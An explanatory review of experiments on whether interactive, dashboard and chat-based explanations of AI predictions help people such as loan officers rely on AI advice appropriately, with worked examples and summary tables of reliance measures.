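# Do interactive explanations help people use AI assistance well, or do they reinforce human biases?

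## What is an interactive explanation, and how is its benefit measured?

An interactive explanation is an account of an AI system's output that users can explore by editing the input, choosing which information to see, or asking questions. The idea comes from explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to their users. Experiments in this field have mostly used static explanations, which appear beside the AI's output and which users cannot question or change. An example is a list of the factors that most influenced the output.

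People mainly encounter these explanations when making decisions they remain responsible for. For example, a loan officer, a judge deciding on bail or a doctor reading a scan gets a model's prediction and then decides whether to follow it. Because models make mistakes, an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps the person follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong prediction more convincing.

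### One loan application, four interfaces

In a hypothetical case, an applicant with a middling income and no credit history asks for a fairly large loan. A model trained on past loan records predicts that she is not creditworthy, and a loan officer has to decide whether to approve the loan.

With a static explanation, the officer sees the prediction next to a bar chart with one bar for each item in the application. The longest bar, for the missing credit history, points towards refusal. A shorter bar for the loan amount points the same way, and a short bar for income points towards approval. The chart shows feature importance, a measure of how much each part of the input pushed the AI towards its prediction.

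LIME is a common method for calculating feature importance that needs no access to the inside of the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes how it works. The software generates many altered copies of the application and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the resulting predictions, prioritising the copies that most resemble the real application. The simple model's weights become the bars. They approximate how the original model behaves on applications very similar to this one, but LIME offers no formal guarantee even for those, and the bars may be badly wrong for other applications. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, and a bar chart can look convincing without being faithful.

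The same screen could show a counterfactual explanation, which is an example of a small change to the input that would have changed the AI's prediction. An example might be that the model would have rated this applicant creditworthy if the applicant had a credit history on file. This describes only the model's prediction and does not mean that an applicant with a credit history would repay.

With what-if editing, the officer searches for such changes herself. She halves the loan and the prediction stays the same, then she restores the amount, adds a credit history, and the prediction flips. Because she picks the changes, she can check a suspicion, for instance that a second earner in the household doesn't affect the prediction. But she learns nothing about changes she doesn't think to try.

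A dashboard puts several explanation methods on one screen. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) built one in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* for a loan task with eleven items per application. Its tabs held a plot of how one item, such as income, affects predictions in general; a feature importance chart for the current applicant; the smallest change that would flip the prediction; a what-if editor; and the path to the prediction through a decision tree. Users opened whichever tab seemed useful.

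The same researchers built these five methods into a chat. In the basic version, users picked questions from buttons and menus and had to see at least two different kinds of answer before ending the chat. In another version, an agent running on GPT-4, a large language model, accepted typed questions, matched each one to a suitable method and put the result into words. GPT-4 did not make the loan prediction being explained.

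The officer could learn from any of the four interfaces that the missing credit history mattered. The interfaces differ mainly in who decides what she looks at next and in how much she must already know to ask a question.

### Why researchers expected interaction to help

Much of the case for interaction comes from research on how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and criticized most work on explainable AI for relying on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and they often don't say what the foil is.

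An officer who asks why the model turned down the applicant may have any of several foils in mind. She may want to know why it did not approve the loan, or why it turned down this woman when it approved her neighbour on the same income. These questions have different answers, but a fixed bar chart gives the same one every time. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user who asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle needs to hear that the animal has eight legs. If the user then objects that an octopus also has eight legs, the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

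People also fit their explanations to the listener. In one experiment that Miller recounts, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained his behaviour to somebody else. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they believed the listener already knew about George's character, and about George if they believed the listener already knew the circumstances. A static display cannot make that adjustment because it contains no record of what the reader knows.

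Another study in Miller's survey suggests that showing everyone all the information does not solve the problem. Participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both groups, so the relevant fact had less influence. Miller concluded that in many settings an explanation will have to be interactive, through either language or a visual display, and he asked what a system should do when the person does not accept its explanation.

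Weld and Bansal reached a similar position from the engineering side. A complete trace of a large neural network's calculation would be far too long to follow, so any readable explanation has to leave something out, and the reader of a static explanation cannot find out whether the omission matters. They proposed that users should be able to explore further until they are satisfied. They listed actions that an interactive system should allow, including changing the foil, asking for more detail about one group of cases, asking which training examples had the most influence, editing the input, and correcting the model itself.

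Their example is an image classifier that correctly labels a picture as a fish. The explanation highlights regions of the picture, which makes the user worry that the classifier is relying on the sea anemones in the background. She asks for the training images that influenced the prediction and finds anemones there too. She then edits the background out of her picture and submits it again. A static explanation would not have let her investigate her concern in this way.

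Weld and Bansal also proposed a test of understanding that suits interactive explanations. They define a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how the output will respond to a change in one feature, and can reliably adjust that response. What-if editing lets users practice making these predictions.

Later researchers applied the argument to decision-making. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, described static explanations as a one-way conversation from the AI to the human. They expected a two-way conversation to improve people's decisions as well as their opinion of the assistance. According to He and colleagues, each explanation method answers only one kind of question, while users have many. A dashboard covers more of those questions, but a layperson may not know which tab to open, and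 a conversation can guide her to the right one.

These are good reasons to build interactive explanations, but they do not yet show that people decide better with them. Miller's sources concern people explaining things to each other, and the qualities that make an explanation satisfying in conversation need not be the ones that expose a wrong prediction. Dialogue systems for explanation had existed for decades when Miller wrote, but he noted that the evaluation of EDGE, one of the best known, was anecdotal and involved a small number of people. Weld and Bansal cite a more direct warning from the psychologist Derek Koehler, who found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. If that holds for AI predictions, an explanation will help when the prediction is right and do harm when it is wrong.

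### The record of static explanations

Many researchers judge AI assistance by whether it achieves complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together decide more accurately than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations brought gains where people outperformed the AI and losses where the AI outperformed people.

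*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis, also reports a negative effect for the same comparison with the better of human or AI: −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. AI agents carried out every stage of that review, from searching for articles to extracting numbers, with minimal human involvement, so the exact figure warrants some caution. The two intervals overlap, so the larger effect does not prove that results have become worse. Both figures cover human-AI combinations in general. They show that a pair rarely beats its stronger member, but they do not measure how much an explanation helps or hurts.

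Experiments conflict on whether explanations improve appropriate reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) tabulates earlier experiments, five of which tested feature importance for individual predictions. Two found that it improved appropriate reliance, two found that it made reliance worse, and one found no effect. One of the two that found an improvement, by Wang and Yin, also tested counterfactual explanations and explanations by example, and neither made a difference.

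When people and AI together beat the AI alone, that does not show that static explanations helped. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, such teams did better than the AI at judging the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews and at answering questions from a law school admission test, which Liu and colleagues call a notable exception to the usual pattern. Bansal and colleagues had chosen tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, on the theory that each would then have more to offer the other. But according to the table by Schemmer and colleagues, static feature-importance explanations made reliance worse in this experiment, and only explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence did better.

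A later review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), covers 22 experiments published up to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. It lists both feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. These are rough summaries, based on two studies of feature-based explanations and three of example-based ones. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working one, which is a weakness throughout the literature.

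### Accuracy, agreement and reliance

Studies conflict partly because they measure different things. In that review, 16 of the 22 studies reported accuracy, the most common measure, which is the share of final decisions that are right. Eight reported agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's prediction. Agreement is easy to record, but it can easily be mistaken for success, because a person who accepts every prediction scores 100% no matter how many of the predictions are wrong.

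Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Liu and colleagues call these errors overtrust and undertrust. Trust in the everyday sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the adviser's suggestion is the best one available.

Even these counts don't show whether the AI changed the officer's mind. If her final decision matches a right prediction, she may have already held that view. If it matches a wrong one, the AI may have led her to abandon the right answer, or she may never have had it. Schemmer and colleagues regard this last distinction as ethically important, and they solve the problem by recording what the person thought before seeing the prediction.

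This requires a two-stage design. The officer first decides alone, then sees the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and either keeps her answer or changes it. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The design yields two measures.

- Relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
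- Relative positive self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases in which the person was at first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept her answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this, because the achievable score depends on what kind of errors the AI makes. Some errors are systematic. A model may regularly underrate applicants who have moved from abroad and have no local credit record, and an officer who knows this can learn to overrule it in such cases. Other errors are random and follow no pattern that a person could spot. If all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the model if it were more accurate than the person, and never if it were not, and no explanation could improve on that.

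RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the outset, because nobody can tell who is relying on whom. This matters little for static explanations. With what-if editing, though, an officer might discover while experimenting that she and the model were both wrong, and neither measure would count this as a benefit of the interface. The two-stage design is also somewhat artificial. An officer at work may well see the prediction straight away, and having to commit to an answer beforehand may make people think harder or make them slower to change their minds.

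Many studies also ask participants how useful they found the assistance (its "perceived usefulness"), how much they trusted it and how confident they felt. These ratings can't replace behavioural measures. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose tasks included predicting reoffending, interactive explanations made people rate the assistance as more useful but did not improve their decisions.

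### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measures can differ. Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge 100 applications, and every application has a right answer, yes or no.

| Who is right at first | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the officer and the AI | 45 |
| Only the AI | 25 |
| Only the officer | 15 |
| Neither | 15 |

Alone, the officer gets 60 cases right and the AI gets 70. They disagree in 40 cases, with only the AI right in 25 and only the officer right in 15. They give the same answer in the other 60, and both are right in 45 of those. The example assumes that the officer sticks to her answer when the AI agrees, so her final score depends on what she does in the 40 disagreements. The number of right final decisions is 45, plus 25 times RAIR, plus 15 times RSR.

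Two officers who start from these same first answers might respond to the AI differently. A cautious officer switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 25 cases where the AI is right, and keeps her own in 9 of the 15 cases where she is right. A compliant officer switches in 15 of the 25, but keeps her own answer in only 4 of the 15.

| Measure | Cautious officer | Compliant officer |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 64% | 64% |
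| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 86% |
| Disagreements that end in a switch | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| RAIR | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| RSR | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Overreliance, among the 30 cases where the AI is wrong | 21 (70%) | 26 (87%) |
| Underreliance, among the 70 cases where the AI is right | 15 (21%) | 10 (14%) |

The compliant officer relies on the AI more than her cautious colleague but decides no better, because she corrects five more of her own mistakes and abandons five more of her own right answers. If a new explanation had made the cautious officer behave like the compliant one, a study measuring only accuracy would find no effect, while one measuring only agreement would find a ten-point rise in acceptance of the AI, which sounds like progress. RAIR and RSR together would show both the extra corrections and the lost right answers.

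The figures also show that both officers are poor at telling good advice from bad. The cautious one switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the disagreements where the AI is right (10 of 25) and in 40% of those where it is wrong (6 of 15), so she does no better than if she had switched at random. Her accuracy still rises above the 60% she achieves alone, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements and so most of her switches are correct. The compliant officer switches in 60% of the disagreements where the AI is right and in 73% of those where it is wrong. If she had switched at random at the same overall rate, her accuracy would have averaged 66.5%, two and a half points higher than she achieved by choosing when to switch.

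For comparison with the 64%, an officer who always followed the AI would score 70%. One who could always tell whether their own answer or the AI's was right would score 85%, since both are wrong in only 15 cases. Complementary performance would mean any score above 70%. An officer with a RAIR of 80% would need an RSR of more than one third to achieve it.

The gap between 64% and 85% thus has two parts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal way to separate them. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, separate from the person's ability to tell cases apart, and measures the losses from each against a rational decision-maker facing the same task. In a simplified form, the cautious officer loses 6 points because she follows the AI too rarely, even for someone who cannot tell the cases apart. She could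 gain the other 15 only by telling them apart. A nudge to follow the AI more often could recover the 6 points, but to do more than a nudge can, an explanation has to help her recover some of the 15.

### The same exchange in real experiments

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues used static feature importance, and its results look different when the two rates of switching are compared. About 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the prediction of a conventional text classifier. Half the participants also saw the words that LIME identified as influential. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half, which gave them enough wrong predictions to study.

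With the highlighted words, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a real improvement, since people who had simply followed the AI more would also have given up more of their own right answers. They describe the participants without explanations as well able to recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in about 28% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right, which suggests they could barely tell good advice from bad. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%. This wider gap may be a real benefit, but the rise in RAIR is at the edge of significance (p = 0.05), and RSR may still have fallen even though the drop was not significant. Final accuracy was 56.3% with explanations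 and 53.9% without, not a significant difference, and neither group achieved complementary performance.

Explanations by example have produced results closer to those of the invented officers. They helped people give up wrong answers but also led them to give up right ones. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only feature importance, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. Their RSR was lower than that of participants who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The direction of both effects is clear enough, but the intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, so one cannot subtract the loss from the gain.

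Explanations in fluent prose, like those from chatbots, have so far had the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations with two forms of AI advice, one that fused several types of data into a single recommendation and one that reported them separately. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the fused advice and by 3.8 points with the separated advice. When the AI was wrong, however, people overruled it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of the explanations on how far people followed the AI did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. The paper cautions against concluding from the gain that people had become better at recognising correct advice. Appropriate reliance can rise without any improvement in judgement if people follow the AI more often in general and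 the AI is right in most of the cases where they disagree with it.

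## Do people understand an AI better when they can adjust its explanations?

A loan officer can understand a model without making better decisions with its help. She may know that it marks applicants down for a missing credit history, and correctly predict its output on new applications, but not know which outputs are wrong. Weld and Bansal's test of understanding covers only how the model behaves, but to decide well she also has to know something about the applicants that the model has missed.

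An early experiment with static displays shows that people can understand a model better without making better use of its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people saw a formula with two features, some saw one with eight, and others saw no formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

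The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual, and this disadvantage essentially disappeared. The formula had apparently given people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout.

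Understanding a model still has value of its own. An officer may have to tell an applicant why the bank refused her, and an auditor may need to know whether a model uses a feature that it shouldn't. For these purposes, it matters whether people learn more about a model when they can adjust its explanations.

### Two experiments with opposite results

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 199 people recruited online. A simple linear model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, using fifteen attributes such as test scores and grades. Participants with an interactive interface could change any of an applicant's attributes and see the model's new decision, while those with a static interface could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One interactive and one static interface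 also had a chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Participants then answered twelve questions about the model. In some, they predicted its decision on a new applicant, and in others they chose which of two changes would help an applicant more. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so a correct answer about grades may show only that the model agrees with common sense. For a third type of question, the researchers therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Participants could answer that only from what they had seen the model do.

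The group averages below follow from the regression results that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: list of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

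Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive explanations answered 2.06 more questions correctly and took 4.75 minutes longer. Their coefficients are consistent only if the baseline for both figures includes the control group. Compared with the matching static interface, interaction still clearly improved scores, by 1.8 questions without the chart and 1.5 with it, and took a little over four extra minutes. Trust in the model did not differ between the groups, and some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making admissions decisions, however well they understood it.

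By contrast, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, found that people given more ways to explore an explanation were more satisfied but scored no better on a test of understanding. Their 80 participants advised a fictional customer about the price that a model had set for her car insurance. All of them saw a card for each feature showing its effect on the price. Half could also sort the cards and open pages of examples, which showed, for instance, what the customer would have paid with a different car. Satisfaction on a six-point scale was 4.53 with these extra options and 4.11 without them. Scores on the 22-question test were 14.68 and 15.13 respectively, which was not a significant difference.

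The two experiments differed in both the interaction they offered and how they tested understanding. Cheng's participants could try any combination of attributes, whereas Bove's opened examples that the designers had prepared. Many of Bove's questions were about whether a feature affected Marianne's price and in which direction, which the cards in every version already showed. Bove and colleagues suggest that satisfaction also rose because people expect insurers to be secretive and may welcome any openness.

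Part of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, participants were much worse at working out how a changed input would alter the output than at spotting an incorrect output. The first task also took them about three times as long (without an explanation, roughly 113 seconds compared with 37). The scores are not directly comparable because the tasks had different numbers of answer options, but studies that rely mainly on different types of task could easily reach different conclusions.

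### More control usually brings more information

Even a clear gain such as Cheng's does not show that control itself helped, because participants who could edit an applicant's grades also saw the model's decisions on applicants who were not in the static version. These extra decisions gave them more useful comparisons. If a participant raised only the grades, any change in the decision had to come from the grades. Two applicants from a fixed set usually differ in several ways, so comparing them shows much less about any single attribute.

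This is a confound, meaning that two possible causes changed together and the experiment cannot separate their effects. People may learn more because choosing what to look at makes them form a guess and test it. Or they may learn more because they see more, in which case a static page with the same well-chosen comparisons would work as well and might save four minutes. Bove's experiment had the same confound, since the example pages contained prices that the basic version lacked, but the extra information did not improve understanding there either.

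Other work suggests that an explanation's content can affect understanding even when people have no more control over it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding of the model compared with no explanation. An earlier experiment by Bove and others found that people understood a loan model better after exploring several counterfactuals than after seeing one.

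To separate the effect of control from the effect of information, an experiment has to give all participants access to similar information and vary only who can adjust the explanations. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, using a program that generates counterfactual explanations on request.

### How the program finds a counterfactual

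To search for small changes that flip the prediction, the program needs a definition of "small", because features come on different scales. In this experiment the inputs were five numbers labelled A to E. A ran from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20, so a change of 10 is minor for A and enormous for B. The program therefore divides each change by the feature's range, and it gives every candidate a total cost:

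cost = penalty + sum over the features of (weight × size of change ÷ range)

The penalty is 0 if the candidate flips the prediction and 100 if it does not. With all weights equal to 1, the changes to five features add up to at most 5, so any candidate that flips the prediction ranks above every candidate that doesn't. Among those that flip it, the candidate with the smallest weighted total change ranks first.

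Suppose that either moving A by 20 or moving B by 2 would flip the prediction. The change to A counts as 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 and the change to B counts as 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, so the program selects the smaller change, the one to B. If the weight on B in the formula were 3 instead of 1, the change to B would count as 0.30 and the program would select the change to A.

The system cannot try every combination of values, so it uses an evolutionary search. It starts with a population of candidates, alters some at random, swaps values between others, keeps the best-scoring ones and repeats. It stops when it has enough good candidates or when further rounds bring little improvement. The user then sees the ten best-scoring examples that flip the prediction.

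A person can learn about the model from which features change in the counterfactuals. If A, B and C often change across many examples and D and E hardly ever do, then D and E probably don't matter. Someone who can also exclude features from the search can test this directly. If she excludes A, B and C and the program finds no counterfactual, then D and E cannot flip that prediction by themselves.

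### Who chooses the settings

Kölmel and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 64 students from technical or engineering courses, about half of them from computer science. Few knew much about explainable AI. Each had 30 minutes to work out how the features were related, using ten data points and as many sets of counterfactuals as they wanted. The researchers had generated the data so that features A, B and C determined the outcome F, while D and E depended on each other and had no effect on F. The letters served the same purpose as Cheng's unnamed attributes, which was to keep participants from relying on prior beliefs about the features.

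The three conditions differed in who set the weights and exclusions.

- In the fixed condition, all weights were equal and nobody could exclude a feature.
- In the system-randomized condition, the program picked new weights at random for each set, and each feature had a 15% chance of exclusion. Participants could see these settings but could not change them.
- In the user-controlled condition, participants set the weights and exclusions themselves.

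The researchers expected the randomized condition to produce the best understanding and the highest satisfaction, because it offers variety without making people operate the controls. They also expected user control to be the most tiring, and the results supported only this prediction.

| Average | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
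| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Exploration (data points selected plus sets generated) | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Seconds per data point | 64.71 | 114.09 | 51.79 |

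Objective understanding, confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the conditions. People who could adjust the explanations explored about twice as much as those in the fixed condition, but felt they understood significantly less. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with an illusion of understanding, in which people who see less of a system overestimate how well they understand it.

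The conditions did not give people exactly the same information. Everyone could request unlimited counterfactuals, but people in the fixed condition could not see the ones that other weights would have produced. People also chose how much to look at, and those with control looked at more. The randomized and user-controlled conditions make a fairer comparison, because both gave access to varied settings and differed mainly in whether the user picked them. Scores were 7.67 in the randomized condition and 7.43 in the user-controlled condition, so there is no sign that picking the settings helped.

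### Could 64 people reveal a modest effect?

With about 21 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 1.3 points out of ten. Half a standard deviation would be a respectable benefit for a change of interface, but the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference that size. An 80% chance would require around 64 people per condition, which is as many as took part in the whole experiment. Kölmel and colleagues report no such calculation.

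Based on the published averages and their spread, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control, compared with the fixed condition, runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6. The top of that range is about 0.4 standard deviations. In Cheng's experiment, the interactive interfaces beat the matching static ones by about 0.8 standard deviations. A benefit that large from user control looks unlikely in Kölmel's task, though a modest one remains possible.

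The test may also have been too easy to show a difference. Average scores were above seven out of ten in every condition, which left limited room for improvement, and a model with only three relevant features may be easy to work out with any interface. Scores by question type can't settle this, because the paper gives averages above 2 for a type of question that it describes as having only two items. Counterfactuals may also be a difficult kind of explanation. In a loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people reported understanding them less well than explanations based on feature importance.

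Together, the two experiments suggest that much of Cheng's gain came from what the interactive users saw. This is an inference, because the experiments used different tasks, models and kinds of control. Cheng's participants edited the input, while Kölmel's adjusted the settings of a search and could not enter their own data points. Nobody has yet repeated Cheng's experiment with a static group that sees the same edited applicants as the interactive group.

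### What control costs the user

The evidence on effort is firmer. In Kölmel's experiment, people with control reported more frustration than people in the fixed and randomized conditions. The control and randomized groups both reported more mental demand than the fixed group. A user with sliders has to learn what the sliders do, decide which one to move, and work out whether a new set of examples reflects her change or something about the model.

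Many participants responded by simplifying the task. When they had control, they excluded 33% of the features on average, compared with 14% when the program chose at random. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this mainly as a way of coping with complexity, though it might have been the targeted testing described above. They point out that people can benefit from such controls only if they already have a hypothesis to test, which beginners often lack.

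*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that classify pictures of birds. Participants liked controls that revealed an explanation gradually or showed less of it. They were overwhelmed by controls that changed the explanation itself, including a tool for editing the picture that could produce 64 versions. Yet some participants used this tool to clear up a confusing static explanation, and then interpreted it more accurately. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the interfaces. A tool for editing the input may therefore be most useful once people have a specific question, and a burden when it is the first thing they see.

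### An adjustable chart and a fixed one

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what people do after using an adjustable explanation. In it, 360 people judged whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. During training on five mushrooms, everyone saw the model's estimated probability and a feature importance chart made with SHAP, a widely used alternative to LIME. Half could edit the mushroom's features and watch the probability and chart change, while the other half saw a fixed chart.

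Editing made no significant difference to participants' satisfaction with the explanations or the trust they reported after training. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing helped them understand it.

Participants were then shown 20 new mushrooms without an explanation or the model's prediction. For each one, they could answer themselves or let the model decide. They gained 15 points if the answer was right and lost either 10 or 25 if it was wrong. They let the model decide only 35% of the time, and this share did not differ significantly between people who had used the adjustable chart and those who had used the fixed one.

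Most of them would have done better by delegating more. Nearly nine in ten said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms, and they were wrong on 44.8% of the cases they judged themselves, while the model was wrong on about 20% of the cases they gave it. At those error rates, someone facing the 25-point penalty would lose about 3 points per mushroom on average by answering alone and gain about 7 by delegating.

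## Does a conversation about an AI's prediction lead to better decisions?

Adjustable explanations leave users to work out what to try next, which is hard for beginners. A chat interface can do some of that work. People tend to like chat interfaces, but the experiments described here give little evidence that people make better decisions with them than with a dashboard or a menu of fixed questions. In the experiment that measured reliance most closely, people who used a chat accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw no explanation.

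### How a chat produces its answers

The chats in these experiments explain the output of a separate program, such as a loan model or an automated planner.

Suppose the officer types, "Would the model approve her for half the amount?" The software first matches the question to an explanation method, in this case what-if editing. It then picks out the item to change and its new value, feeds the altered application to the loan model, and puts the result into a sentence. For a different question, it might calculate feature importance or search for a counterfactual instead.

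A scripted chat uses buttons to match each question to a fixed method. A language model can also match questions that the designers did not anticipate, and it can interpret follow-ups that the officer leaves mostly unstated, such as "And with a second earner?" In both cases, a calculation supplies the content of the answer, so the language model does not have to make up a reason why the loan model refused the applicant.

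A language model can still make mistakes when it interprets the question or words the answer. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions that people had asked in a chat about a planning problem. The language model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91 questions. In most of the other cases, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or answered without running the calculation. The study did not measure how accurately the model worded the results. Even a well-worded answer is subject to the faults of the method used to produce it, such as the approximations in LIME.

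TalkToModel, an early system of this kind published by Slack and colleagues in 2023, gave researchers reason for optimism. He and colleagues, whose own chat it inspired, report that most participants preferred TalkToModel and that people performed better with it. Their summary does not specify the task, so better performance could mean answering more questions about a model correctly, as in Cheng's admissions experiment, or making better decisions with the model's help. He and colleagues considered the effect on trust and appropriate reliance an open question and designed an experiment to measure it.

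### Ten loan applications and five interfaces

The experiment had 306 participants, recruited online. Each judged the same ten loan applications, first alone and then with the model's prediction. The model was correct on seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people working without the model were right about 60% of the time, so most participants could benefit from its advice. Participants earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision.

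The five groups differed in what accompanied the prediction:

- One group saw no explanation.
- One had the dashboard with its five explanation methods.
- One had the scripted chat, which offered the same methods.
- One had a steered chat, which was the scripted chat with extra prompts about the participant's own reasons for her first answer.
- One had the GPT-4 chat.

He and colleagues expected the scripted chat to produce better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than the dashboard. They also expected steering to increase trust and appropriate reliance further.

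| Average | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR (wrong answers corrected when the AI was right) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right answers kept when the AI was wrong) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
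| Right predictions followed (of 7) | 5.30 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 5.95 | 6.10 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 3) | 2.10 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059), and every group averaged less than the 70% that people would have scored by always accepting the prediction. The scripted chat group did best, averaging two percentage points more than the dashboard group. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and their spread, runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the chat may have a modest advantage or none.

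### More agreement without better judgement

The rows for right and wrong predictions followed are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from accuracy and agreement because every decision was a yes or a no. If a person followed *r* right predictions and *w* wrong ones, her agreement with the AI over ten applications is *r* + *w*. Her number of correct decisions is *r* + (3 − *w*), since she is also correct when she overrules one of the three wrong predictions. For the group without explanations, *r* + *w* = 7.4 and *r* + 3 − *w* = 6.2, which gives *r* = 5.3 and *w* = 2.1.

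The scripted chat had the highest accuracy, five points above no explanation. That gain is what one would expect if the chat had made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. On average, people without explanations rejected 1.7 right predictions and 0.9 wrong ones. People with the scripted chat agreed with the AI on 1.5 more applications. If the first group had accepted 1.5 more predictions, chosen at random from those they rejected, they would have followed about 1.0 more right predictions and 0.5 more wrong ones, which matches the increases in the scripted-chat group.

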